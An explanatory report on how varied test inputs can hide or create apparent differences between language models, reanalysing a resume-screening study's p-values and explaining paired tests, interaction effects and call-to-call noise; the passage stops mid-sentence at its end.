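# How Varied Test Inputs Can Hide Differences Between AI Models

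## Comparing models on a shared set of inputs

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now review contracts, rate clinical interviews and screen job applicants. Organisations usually compare models by their average scores on the same material, but averages can mislead. In *Signal or Noise?*, Varshney and Ganuthula (2025) had three models score resumes out of 100 for an associate product manager's job. The models' averages ranged from 50.5 to 72.8 on ten copies of one resume, but only from 64.3 to 66.6 on ten different resumes. One model therefore looks far harsher than the rest on the copied resume, while all three look nearly identical on the different ones.

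### What goes into a score

A comparison needs models, inputs, calls and a score. An input is whatever the model has to judge or answer, such as a resume, an exam question or a scenario. A call is one submission of one input to one model. Evaluators often repeat calls because the same model may score the same resume differently the next time. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) ran each of four open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) 20 times on each of 210 resumes, for a total of 16,800 evaluations. Every model scored every resume, which statisticians call a crossed design.

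Ten copies of one resume make a single-input test, and ten different resumes make a varied-input test. In either case, the evaluator seldom cares about those particular resumes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and the evaluator wants to know the model's average score over that population.

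It helps to take a single score apart. Write $X_{mir}$ for the score that model $m$ gives to input $i$ on call $r$. Then

$$X_{mir} = \mu + a_m + b_i + c_{mi} + e_{mir}$$

or, in words, score = overall mean + model effect + input effect + model-by-input interaction + call-to-call noise. The model effect $a_m$ is how much higher or lower a model scores than the others, on average over all inputs of the kind tested. The input effect $b_i$ is how much higher or lower an input scores than the others, on average over the models; a strong resume has a large positive one. The interaction $c_{mi}$ is a model's particular leniency or harshness towards a particular input, beyond what the model effect and the input effect already explain. Whatever changes when the evaluator submits the same input again goes into the noise, $e_{mir}$.

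Educational testing has long broken scores down this way, with pupils in place of models. The interaction is the least familiar part. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a model that has memorised one question and so does better on it than its general ability or the question's difficulty would predict. With resumes, one model might put great weight on internships and another hardly any.

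The scores below are invented. Suppose that each is an average over so many calls that the noise has gone.

| | Resume 1 | Resume 2 | Resume 3 | Resume 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 70 | 60 | 48 | 65 |
| Model B | 62 | 76 | 50 | 72 | 65 |
| Average of A and B | 72 | 73 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Interaction, model A | +10 | −3 | +5 | −12 | 0 |
| Interaction, model B | −10 | +3 | −5 | +12 | 0 |

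Model A's 82 for resume 1 is the overall mean of 65, plus a model effect of 0, plus an input effect of 7 (both models like this resume), plus an interaction of 10. Model B's 62 has the same first three parts and an interaction of −10. (The model effect of 0 is only an estimate from four resumes. Over all resumes of this kind it might well be something else.)

An evaluator who tested the two models on resume 1 alone would find A 20 points more generous. On resume 4 alone, A would be 24 points harsher. Concluding from either gap that the models differ in general would be a false difference, because the gap holds only for that resume. More calls on the same resume would not help, because every call includes both the model effect and the interaction, and one resume gives no way to separate them. Averaging over all four resumes cancels the interactions, and both models average 65. If an evaluator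 concluded from these equal averages that the models behave alike, that would be false convergence, because the averages hide real differences between the models.

Repeated calls also help separate the interaction from the noise. With one call for each model and resume, A's extra 10 points for resume 1 could be a lasting preference or a lucky draw. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) uses a longer version of the same sum, because another model marks the answers, and makes the same point: "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor." Anand also audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four state whether the evaluation ran more than once. Repeated calls can mislead, however. In Anand's experiment, the service that relayed the calls had stored earlier answers and at first returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the noise look like zero.

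The amount of noise depends on the model. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured it on a code-writing benchmark and found intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. Here, an intraclass correlation is the share of the variance (a measure of spread) in a model's scores that comes from differences between tasks. The remaining 5% to 41% of the variance was noise between runs of the same task.

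### Three meanings of "the models agree"

Do models A and B agree? If the question is whether they have equal averages, the table's answer is yes, exactly.

The two models rank the resumes differently. Model A puts them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and model B puts them in the order 2, 4, 1, 3. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, is zero, so knowing A's ranking doesn't help in guessing B's.

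An evaluator may also want to know whether both models give each resume the same score, or lead to the same decision. No resume in the table gets the same score from both models. If the employer shortlists everyone at 65 or above, A's scores put candidates 1 and 2 on the list, while B's put candidates 2 and 4 on it. Both lists have two names, but whether candidates 1 and 4 are shortlisted depends on which model the employer bought.

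Two models that give identical scores on every input also agree in the other ways, but models can agree in those ways without giving identical scores. A model that scored every resume 15 points lower than model A would rank them in the same order but shortlist only candidate 1. Even models with equal averages and identical rankings can shortlist different candidates. Scores of 95, 64, 56 and 45 average 65, as A's do, and keep A's order, but candidate 2 falls below the same cutoff.

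Real models also differ in these ways. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 open models with various wordings and scoring rules to make 880 raters, and applied them to 189 interviews whose subjects had also completed a standard depression questionnaire. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were almost equally good at ranking people who screened positive on the questionnaire above those who did not. Out of 100 interviewees, Qwen would flag 24 for further assessment and Mistral would flag 80. Raters disagreed over whom to flag mostly because they flagged different numbers of people, and the lenient raters generally flagged everyone the strict ones did, plus others.

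Lin next gave every rater the same number of places to fill, which removed the effect of general leniency. Pairs of reasonably accurate raters still made different choices for 18% of the participants. In the five-part split of the variance in scores, choice of model accounted for 30.0%, lasting differences between participants for 10.5%, the interaction between model and participant for 8.1%, and the answer format, which shifted some models more than others, for 15.8%. So the model effect was the larger problem, but removing it would not have made the raters interchangeable. Larger models ranked people better but were not better calibrated, which suggests that size alone does not solve the problem, at least among the open models that Lin tried.

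The rate at which models disagree does not show why they disagree. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a study of resume screening, three language models reached different final judgments on 39% of resumes. One of them, GPT-5.1, gave higher scores on average than the other two, so some unknown part of the 39% may come from more lenient scoring overall rather than different assessments of particular candidates.

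Models that give the same score can also make different decisions. Roy and colleagues asked four models for both a score from 0 to 100 and a yes-or-no shortlist decision, then found the score cutoff that best matched each model's decisions. The best cutoff was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. By these cutoffs, a score of 60 corresponds to a yes from the first two models and a no from the other two. The cutoff of 73 is approximate, because it matched DeepSeek's and GPT-OSS's decisions with just under 80% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on yes decisions and on no decisions).

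### Significance tests and p-values

An evaluator who compares the models' average scores over ten resumes has to allow for luck, because those averages would probably differ a little even if the models had the same average over all resumes. The standard way to do this is a significance test. The test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference, and works out what results chance would then tend to produce. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) insist in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that every other assumption behind the calculation must also be true, a condition that textbooks tend to omit. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less.

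For the ten different resumes, Varshney and Ganuthula obtained a p-value of 0.892. If the three models had equal averages, about 89 of every 100 such tests would show gaps at least as large as theirs. Because this calculation assumes equal averages, the result does not mean there is an 89% chance that the averages are equal.

A large p-value also doesn't generally support equality over other hypotheses. The same scores might be just as unsurprising if the models differed by five points and the test were too small to detect it. Greenland and colleagues illustrate this with two trials that have the same observed difference of 3, one twice as precise as the other. The more precise trial gives p = 0.003 and the less precise one p = 0.13. A reader who sorts results into "effect" and "no effect" would say the trials conflict, even though the observed difference is the same in both.

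Trained researchers often make this mistake. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the finding as the absence of an effect. This counts soft wording such as "the groups were similar" as an error, which some readers will find strict, but they estimated that 54% to 62% claim outright that the effect does not exist in the population. The way results are presented seems to matter. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews research by Fidler in which 39% of Australian students took a non-significant test result to mean "no effect", compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes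 reasonably compatible with the data. To argue that two averages are equal for practical purposes, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the gap is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

Even a conclusive answer about whether two models have the same average would not show whether they agree in other ways. The observed gap between the averages of models A and B is zero, so an ordinary test of those averages would give p = 1, the largest possible value, but the two models would still make opposite decisions on candidates 1 and 4.

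### What depends on the answer

Averages are useful to an employer choosing between vendors because a more lenient model sends more applications to the human recruiters. A and B have matching averages, so they would give the recruiters the same workload, but half the shortlist would be different people. An employer who saw only the averages might choose between them on price and miss this difference. How much it matters depends on what the employer owes the candidates and on whether one shortlist is better, and neither can be determined from the averages.

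When one model replaces another in a running system, changes to particular outputs matter more, because people and software have come to rely on them. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) examined migrations between commercial models, using repeated calls on every item. In the six comparisons where the average improved, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items got reliably worse. Across all nine comparisons, the study found 457 reliable changes on single items, none of which could have been established with one call per model.

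Disagreement between models is useful when one checks the other, because a second model that always gave the same answer would catch no errors. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested this kind of check on models that have to click on objects in images, flagging a task when two answers to it disagreed. A repeat call to GPT-6.1 caught 4 of its 23 errors, while a call to a different model caught 14. Twenty-three errors is a small sample, but the result fits the split of a score given above. A repeat call draws fresh noise but leaves the interaction between model and input unchanged, whereas a different model has different interactions. In the same study, a second call to the same model repeated between 64% and 83% of the errors.

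## The resume experiment that reported false convergence

Varshney and Ganuthula's study, posted on 8 July 2025, examined whether language models apply a consistent standard when they screen resumes or score them largely at random, and how their scores compare with professional recruiters'. The claim that varied resumes can hide differences between models rests on one of the study's several comparisons, and two of the others gave the opposite result.

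### How the experiment worked

Varshney and Ganuthula collected 30 anonymised resumes for product manager jobs. They drew ten at random to make a varied set, and copied one resume ten times to make an identical set. They do not say whether the copied resume was one of the ten. Claude, GPT and Gemini then scored both sets against a job description that listed the duties, pay and location (Gurgaon, India).

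The models did this in several contexts. In one, they saw the job description without a company profile. In another, they also read a profile of a multinational software firm with offices in more than 20 locations, a clear hierarchy and structured training. In a third, the profile described a startup with one office, a flat structure, loosely defined roles and little formal training. For the varied resumes only, a further context cut the job description to a title, a short summary and the core requirements.

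Each model received all ten resumes together, with instructions to act as a company's head of talent acquisition, score "the 10 resumes attached in this chat" out of 100, and explain how it had divided the 100 points. Every average in the study therefore comes from one list of ten scores.

Three human recruiters scored the same material using their own marking schemes. With no company named, their averages for the copied resume were 42.5, 60.0 and 62.5. GPT's average for that resume was 50.5, lower than two of the three recruiters, although Varshney and Ganuthula conclude that the recruiters consistently marked lower than the models. One recruiter gave every candidate zero in some later conditions, possibly from fatigue. Because the recruiters' averages were up to 20 points apart on a single resume, they are not a firm standard for deciding which model judged it correctly.

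### What the models scored

| Context | Resumes | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Highest minus lowest | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company | Identical | 69.4 | 50.5 | 72.8 | 22.3 | 10.68 |
| No company | Varied | 66.6 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| Multinational | Identical | 66.5 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 10.2 | 2.59 |
| Multinational | Varied | 67.5 | 58.5 | 73.5 | 15.0 | 4.66 |
| Startup | Identical | 73.3 | 77.8 | 73.6 | 4.5 | 0.70 |
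| Startup | Varied | 61.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 | 14.1 | 3.83 |
| Reduced description | Varied | 65.6 | 82.9 | 72.0 | 17.3 | 7.70 |

The F values come from an analysis of variance (ANOVA), a significance test for comparing several averages at once. With ten scores per model,

$$F = \frac{10 \times \text{variance of the three averages}}{\text{average variance of the scores within a model}}$$

If the models had equal averages over all such scores, F would usually be near 1. An F of 10.68 means the three averages are much further apart than expected from the scatter of individual scores, while an F of 0.11 means they are unusually close together.

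### The case that varied resumes hid something

Varshney and Ganuthula infer from the two results with no company named that the models' convergence was false, because resume diversity "masked model-specific evaluation biases". They warn that the apparent agreement could mislead users about how consistent these systems are.

The models, the prompt and the job description stayed the same, and only the resumes changed. An employer who had seen only the varied test would not have known that choosing between GPT and Gemini changed at least one candidate's score by 22 points.

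GPT averaged 20.6 points below the mean of the other two models on the copied resume, but 1.7 points below it on the varied resumes. If all the scores were independent, this change of 18.9 points would be about three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in such a figure), which is hard to attribute to chance. The contrast therefore doesn't depend on one result falling just inside the significance threshold and the other just outside.

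The three models had almost the same average score on the ten varied resumes when they saw the full job description. With most of the description removed, GPT's average rose from 64.3 to 82.9 while Claude's fell by a point. This also suggests that the models score resumes differently, since otherwise their averages would presumably have moved together.

The models' stated marking schemes also differ. With no company named, GPT's scheme gave 30% of the marks to relevant work experience and 20% to internships, while Claude's gave 15–25% to product thinking and analysis and 10–15% to cultural fit. On those weights, a candidate with three internships and no evidence of product analysis should do better with GPT than with Claude. However, Varshney and Ganuthula did not test whether the models' scores followed their stated schemes.

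The equal averages may well have hidden differences between the models, but it is less clear that these were "biases" in the sense of general leniency or harshness. If GPT were generally about 20 points harsher on resumes of this kind, the average over ten of them should show it, unless those ten happened to offset it. If GPT was harsh towards the copied resume in particular, the gap was a model-by-input interaction, and an evaluator who saw only that resume would have reported a false difference. These two explanations lead to opposite advice about which test to trust, and one copied resume is not enough to tell which is right.

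### The other contexts went the opposite way

In the other contexts, the gap between models grew when the resumes varied, from 10.2 to 15.0 points for the multinational and from 4.5 to 14.1 for the startup. If varied resumes tended to hide differences between models, the gap should have shrunk there too. Averaged over the three contexts that have both kinds of test, the gap was 12.3 points for identical copies and 10.5 for varied resumes, which is hardly a difference.

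The startup result is nearly the reverse of the famous one, because here the single-input test could have led to a false finding of convergence. On the copied resume, the three models were within 5 points of each other, and an evaluator who tested only that resume might have called them interchangeable. On the varied resumes, GPT was more than 12 points above both of the others.

For the multinational, the difference between GPT and Claude even reversed direction. GPT scored the copied resume 9.6 points higher than Claude did, but scored the varied resumes 9.0 points lower on average.

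Varshney and Ganuthula noticed some of this. They suggest that company context and candidate diversity combine to amplify the differences between models for the multinational, and they remark that varied resumes disrupted the agreement seen for the startup. But they also report the startup difference as non-significant, with an incorrect p-value of 0.344. This error makes it look as though varied resumes removed the evidence of a difference in two of the three contexts.

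### Recalculating the p-values

A p-value from this kind of test depends only on F and on two counts, called degrees of freedom. Here they are 2 (the three models minus one) and 27 (the 30 scores minus the three averages). When the first count is 2, the formula is short enough for a pocket calculator:

$$p = \left(1 + \frac{2F}{27}\right)^{-13.5}$$

For the startup and the varied resumes, F is 3.83, so the bracket is 1 + 7.66/27, or 1.284. Raising that to the power −13.5 gives a p-value of 0.034, so the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. The printed value of 0.344 seems to have a misplaced decimal point.

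The table below lists the paper's p-values next to recalculated ones, which do not appear in the paper. The last column, also recalculated, shows the spread of scores within a model.

| Context | Resumes | Printed p | Recalculated p | Spread within a model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company | Identical | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 11.6 |
| No company | Varied | 0.892 | 0.896 | 11.0 |
| Multinational | Identical | 0.094 | 0.094 | 11.2 |
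| Multinational | Varied | 0.018 | 0.018 | 11.1 |
| Startup | Identical | 0.504 | 0.505 | 9.5 |
| Startup | Varied | 0.344 | 0.034 | 12.4 |
| Reduced description | Varied | 0.002 | 0.002 | 10.0 |

Five of the seven p-values match, apart from rounding. The other error also looks like a lost zero, because an F of 10.68 gives 0.0004, not 0.004. Correcting it strengthens the evidence but changes no conclusion, while correcting the startup error does change one. At the 5% level, the models differed significantly in one of the three tests with identical copies and in three of the four with varied resumes.

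Running seven tests makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance, so the startup result warrants some caution. Varshney and Ganuthula mention a correction that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. With that rate limited to 5%, the startup result narrowly misses significance. The results for the multinational and the reduced description, both with varied resumes, remain significant, as does the result for identical copies with no company.

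Such mistakes are common. For *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) used a program called statcheck to recompute more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic and degrees of freedom. In one in eight papers, the mismatch was serious enough that it may have changed a conclusion, as it did for the startup.

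The resume study has other slips. The abstract reports significant differences in four of eight model-only conditions, but the results cover seven, and the stated total of 420 evaluations also fits seven (six evaluators, ten scores each). In the tests that include the human experts, the same three p-values (0.0015, 0.0007 and 0.0065) appear for identical and for varied resumes, although the F values differ. The finding that evaluators differed still holds, because all of those F values are above 11, and with six evaluators an F value above about 5 gives a p-value below 0.001. However, the printed figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

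### Why the significance disappeared

A large p-value can come from averages that lie close together or from scores that scatter widely. Varied resumes might plausibly add scatter, since strong candidates score higher than weak ones, and enough scatter would drown even a large gap between models. The paper does not give every model's spread in every condition, but rearranging the formula for F recovers the typical one:

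$$\text{spread within a model} = \sqrt{\frac{10 \times \text{variance of the three averages}}{F}}$$

With identical copies and no company, the variance of 69.4, 50.5 and 72.8 is 144.3. Multiplying that by ten and dividing by 10.68 gives 135, and the square root is 11.6 points. This is a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from its model's average. The same calculation gives 11.0 for the varied resumes.

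The varied resumes added no scatter, so extra scatter did not hide the gap in this experiment, though it can in others. The spread would have had to reach almost 21 points to push the p-value for the 22-point gap above 0.05. The averages did change, mostly GPT's, which rose by 13.8 points between the copied resume and the varied ones, while Claude's fell by 2.8 and Gemini's by 7.4.

The recovered spreads are puzzling. Scores for ten copies of one resume should differ only through noise, whereas ten different resumes also differ in quality, so the varied resumes should have the wider spread. They did not in the no-company and multinational conditions. Either the models scored the ten candidates nearly equally, or the scores for identical copies varied for some reason besides ordinary noise.

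### Ten scores from one chat

Other experiments suggest that a spread of 10 to 12 points is too large to be ordinary noise. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, submitted three nameless resumes six times each to each of 13 versions of commercial models, opening a new chat every time. In 34 of the 39 model-resume pairs, the standard deviation was 5 points or less on a scale from 1 to 100, and the largest was 9.8. For the ChatGPT and Claude versions, it never exceeded 4 points.

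The resume study's results suggest that the differences among copies were not independent noise. Varshney and Ganuthula compared each model's scores between contexts using paired t-tests, which match the first copy in one context with the first copy in another, the second with the second, and so on. If the differences were independent noise, this matching would be arbitrary, and the variance of the changes would be close to the sum of the variances in the two contexts. For the no-company and multinational contexts, that sum averages about 262 per model, but the printed t values imply a variance of only about 92. For the no-company and startup contexts, the figures are 226 and 84.

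If those printed values are right, a copy that scored well in one context tended to score well in the next, with a correlation above 0.6, even though every copy was the same resume. The cause may have been a copy's position in the list or its file name. Varshney and Ganuthula do not state whether they opened a new chat for each context, so earlier scores may also have remained in the chat. Whatever the cause, ten copies scored in one chat are not ten independent measurements of how a model rates the resume.

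When a model scores ten resumes in one chat, one score can easily affect another, because the model can read all the resumes before scoring any of them and can read the scores it has already written. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured this kind of influence by having models judge the same 2,000 items one at a time and in random batches of 25. Putting an item in a different batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers for five small open-weight models, and 6% to 15% for four larger ones.

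Xie and Alanwar also edited half-finished replies. When they replaced a model's earlier verdicts with verdicts from another batch, 7% to 23% of the decisions on the next item changed. When they replaced the texts of the other items, 9% to 26% changed. Models therefore respond both to the neighbouring items and to their own earlier verdicts.

Batching can also create a gap between models, which matters more for a comparison of averages. Judging comments one at a time, Gemma-4 flagged 49% as harmful and GLM-4 flagged 48%. In batches, Gemma-4 flagged 31% of the same comments and GLM-4 still flagged 48%, so the gap grew from one percentage point to 17. These models were much smaller than Claude, GPT or Gemini, and they chose between a few categories instead of giving marks out of 100, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but some effect seems likely.

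Scoring different candidates side by side might also pull averages together. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had two models decide which papers to include in a literature review, judging them singly or in batches of 20. In the four reviews where few papers belonged, batching made Llama-3.3-70B include more papers. In the one review where about half belonged, batching lowered the share it included by 25 percentage points. Hida and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that the model may move towards an intermediate inclusion rate when it sees many papers at once. Something similar could have brought the three averages for varied resumes to about 65. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same ten resumes produced averages from 58.5 to 82.9 in other contexts.

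Earlier scores can also act as anchors. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight models marked 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note giving a low score for a previous attempt. The score in the note was random, so it carried no information. Yet GPT-4.1's marks were 0.41 points lower with the note, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's were 0.71 points lower. The note also labelled the text as a revision, which may account for part of the drop. If the first score in a list of resumes has a similar effect, a low one could lower the nine that follow.

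This undermines the significance tests. The F test treats the ten scores from a chat as independent and compares the gap between models with the scatter within each chat. If a model happens to settle on a harsh marking scheme in one chat, all ten scores shift together, and the scatter within that chat doesn't reflect the shift. Hida and colleagues likewise warn that decisions sharing a prompt in their own study may be correlated, so the usual methods may understate the uncertainty.

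Suppose that all the scores on a model's list shift up or down together from one chat to the next, with a standard deviation of 8 points (an invented figure). Three equally lenient models would then show a gap of 22 points or more in over 10% of comparisons, whereas the F test gives a probability of 0.0004. The study can't show how large the real shifts were, because it seems to have used only one chat for each combination of model, context and resume set.

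For the copied resume, adding the multinational's profile raised GPT's average score from 50.5 to 76.1, and adding the startup's raised it to 77.8. Varshney and Ganuthula interpret these increases as strong sensitivity to context. But on the varied resumes, the multinational's profile lowered GPT's average by 5.8 points. The profile may have suited the copied resume and not the others. Or GPT may have happened to score low in the chat that produced the 50.5, in which case the most striking contrast in the study is an accident. Running the same prompt in five or ten new chats would have easily distinguished these possibilities.

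### Model versions, pairing and the 10% threshold

Varshney and Ganuthula name the model families but not the versions, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Versions from one company can differ as much as models from rival companies. Webster found that two ChatGPT versions gave an underqualified candidate average scores of 65.8 and 43.3, a gap of 22.5 points. Two Gemini versions were 29 points apart on the same resume. For a well-qualified finance candidate, however, the two ChatGPT versions' scores were within a quarter of a point. A finding that GPT is harsher than Gemini therefore describes two unidentified products in 2025 and, in this case, their scores for one resume.

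The analysis of the varied resumes also ignored the fact that all three models scored the same ten resumes. A paired comparison could have subtracted one model's score from another's for each candidate, removing the differences in candidate quality. The one-way ANOVA treats the scores as if each model had scored a separate group of candidates, which usually makes a real gap harder to detect. With a paired comparison, the 2-point gap with no company would still have been small, but the gaps for the multinational and the startup might have stood out more clearly.

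For their main tests, Varshney and Ganuthula called a result significant if its p-value was below 0.1, and they acknowledge that this raises the risk of false alarms. The choice affects one result in the first table, the one for the multinational and identical copies, where p = 0.094 is significant at their threshold but not at the usual 0.05. With the looser threshold, identical copies reveal differences in two of the three contexts, which makes a single repeated resume look like a more sensitive test than it was.

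### What the study can show

The study gives one example in which models had nearly equal averages over ten candidates but differed widely on a particular copied resume. If that gap was more than an accident of one chat, the example shows that models with the same average can still treat a particular candidate differently. It does not show that varied resumes usually make models look alike. In the two other contexts with both kinds of test, the varied resumes made the models look more different.

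The 30 individual scores behind the three averages, one from each model for each of the ten candidates, could settle whether the no-company result was false convergence. If Claude, GPT and Gemini ranked the candidates in much the same order and gave them similar scores, the convergence was real, at least for those ten. If the models gave high scores to different candidates, the averages hid that disagreement. Varshney and Ganuthula planned to correlate the evaluators' scores in every condition, but they report no correlations.

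## Statistical theory: how varied inputs hide a gap between averages

A varied-input test can make different models look alike in three ways. In swamping, the analysis counts differences between the inputs as noise, so a real gap between the models' averages looks like chance. In cancellation, one model responds more kindly than the other to some inputs and more harshly to the rest, and the averages come out equal. In dilution, the models differ on only a few inputs, and the many others shrink the gap between their averages.

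Swamping is a fault in the analysis, and reanalyzing the same scores fixes it. With cancellation and dilution, the averages are correct, but it is a mistake to assume they describe how the models perform on every input.

### Swamping

Suppose that models 1 and 2 both score the same $n$ inputs, with $r$ calls for each input. Each score is the sum of an overall mean, a model effect, an input effect, an interaction and call-to-call noise, so model 1's average is

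$$\bar X_1 = \mu + a_1 + \bar b + \bar c_1 + \bar e_1$$

where a bar marks an average over the test. Let $B$, $C$ and $E$ be the variances of the input effect, the interaction and the noise. Averaging $n$ independent values divides their variance by $n$. The averaged input effect therefore has variance $B/n$, the averaged interaction $C/n$, and the averaged noise $E/(nr)$, because there are $r$ calls per input.

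An unpaired analysis treats the two averages as if they came from separate sets of inputs. Each average then has variance $(B + C + E/r)/n$. Variances of independent quantities add, so the gap between the averages has twice that variance, and its standard error is the square root:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{2(B + C + E/r)}{n}}$$

But both models scored the same inputs. If the test happens to contain strong resumes, both averages rise by the same $\bar b$, which disappears when the evaluator subtracts one average from the other:

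$$\bar X_1 - \bar X_2 = (a_1 - a_2) + (\bar c_1 - \bar c_2) + (\bar e_1 - \bar e_2)$$

Only the interaction and the noise are left to blur the gap:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{2(C + E/r)}{n}}$$

Nobody needs to know $B$, $C$ or $E$ to use this. The evaluator subtracts the two models' scores for each input, finds the standard deviation of those differences, and divides it by $\sqrt n$. (The formula treats the two models' interactions as independent, which is reasonable when the input effect is an average over many models. With only two models in a table, the interactions are mirror images of each other by construction.)

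In an invented example, model 1's true average score is 5 points higher than model 2's. The standard deviations are 15 points for the input effect, 4 for the interaction and 3 for the noise, so the variances are 225, 16 and 9. Each model scores 20 resumes once. The unpaired standard error is $\sqrt{2 \times 250/20}$, or 5.0 points, and the paired standard error is $\sqrt{2 \times 25/20}$, or 1.6 points.

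If the observed gap is also 5 points, it is 1.0 times the unpaired standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.32, but 3.2 times the paired standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. Two evaluators with the same 40 scores would therefore disagree about whether the difference is significant if only one of them used the paired test.

The unpaired test is even less likely to detect the gap than its ratio of 1.0 suggests. Since both models score the same resumes, the observed gap typically differs from the true gap of 5 points by only about 1.6 points, but it would have to reach about 10 to be significant in the unpaired test. That would happen in roughly one test in a hundred, whereas the paired test would detect the gap about 85% of the time.

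Even an unlimited number of calls would lower the unpaired analysis's standard error only from 5.0 to 4.9, because the differences between resumes would remain. That analysis would need 200 resumes instead of 20 to match the paired result.

Setting $n$ to 1 gives the error in a single-input test. With ten calls per model on one resume, the true standard error for the gap between the models in general is $\sqrt{2(16 + 0.9)}$, or 5.8 points. An evaluator who uses only the scatter among the ten calls would compute $\sqrt{2 \times 0.9}$, or 1.3 points, because one resume gives no information about $C$. The evaluator would therefore make the opposite mistake and underestimate the uncertainty.

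### How much pairing helps with real scores

The gain from pairing depends on how closely the two models' scores rise and fall together from input to input. Dividing one formula by the other gives

$$\frac{SE_{\text{unpaired}}}{SE_{\text{paired}}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{B}{B + C + E/r}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' scores across inputs. In the example it is 0.90, an unusually favourable figure.

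Statisticians have long used paired tests, but Miller gave the first full statement of the method for language-model evaluations. Miller writes the paired variance as the unpaired variance minus $2\,\text{Cov}(x_1, x_2)/n$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two models' expected scores on a question and the covariance measures how much those scores rise and fall together across questions. That covariance is $B$ in this report's notation, so the two formulas agree. Miller calls the improvement "free" because it needs no extra questions or calls.

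Miller's numerical example understates the benefit of pairing. For two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller reports that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives a cut of one half, from 1/6 to 1/12. The error carries over into the paper's sample-size example.

Miller also shows two limits on these formulas. First, repeated calls reduce only the noise. If scores are right-or-wrong and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, making two calls per question instead of one cuts the variance of the model's average by a third, and more calls can never cut it by more than two thirds. Second, $n$ must count independent inputs. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Twenty resumes edited from two templates would likewise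 not count as twenty independent inputs.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used millions of answers and more than 100,000 pairs of models to measure how much these choices matter. Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from a model varying its answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the particular sample of questions. Prediction noise corresponds to $E$. Data noise corresponds to $B + C$ for a single model, but only to the interaction when the evaluator pairs the scores.

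HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows the effect. For typical pairs of models that solve about half of the problems, Wang gives these figures:

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap (percentage points) | Smallest gap with p < 0.05 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
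| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing and averaging help about equally when used alone, and much more when used together. Each removes a different part of the variance, and the part left by using only one is enough to keep the standard error high. In most of the tests Wang examined, prediction noise exceeded the data noise left after pairing. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. An evaluator who has already paired the scores should therefore expect further gains from averaging over repeated calls, at least on tests like these.

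Wang also used the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. One run scored higher throughout, but an unpaired analysis could not distinguish the two. Pairing the scores by task gave a gap 1.7 times its standard error, and also averaging over five successive checkpoints raised that ratio to 3.5.

All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the balance between the two kinds of noise may be different for marks out of 100. Averaging over enough calls also makes even a small gap statistically significant, whether or not the gap matters. For example, a model that is right 61% of the time on every question would differ significantly from one that is right 60% of the time.

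The two analyses differ most in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave 79 models the same 80 creative tasks. Tang and colleagues scored each response for imagination (novelty that the task permits) and hallucination (invention that it does not permit). They then tested all 1,653 pairs of the 58 models that had a usable response to every task for a difference in imagination. They tested each pair twice, once by comparing scores task by task (paired) and once by ignoring which task each score came from (unpaired). After a correction for running so many tests, the paired analysis detected a difference in 54 pairs and the unpaired analysis detected none.

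The variances explain why. Differences between tasks made up 74.5% of the variance in imagination scores, and differences between models only 0.41%. The remaining 25.1% was interaction and noise, which one response per task cannot separate. Two reliability coefficients turn these shares into a verdict on the 80-task averages:

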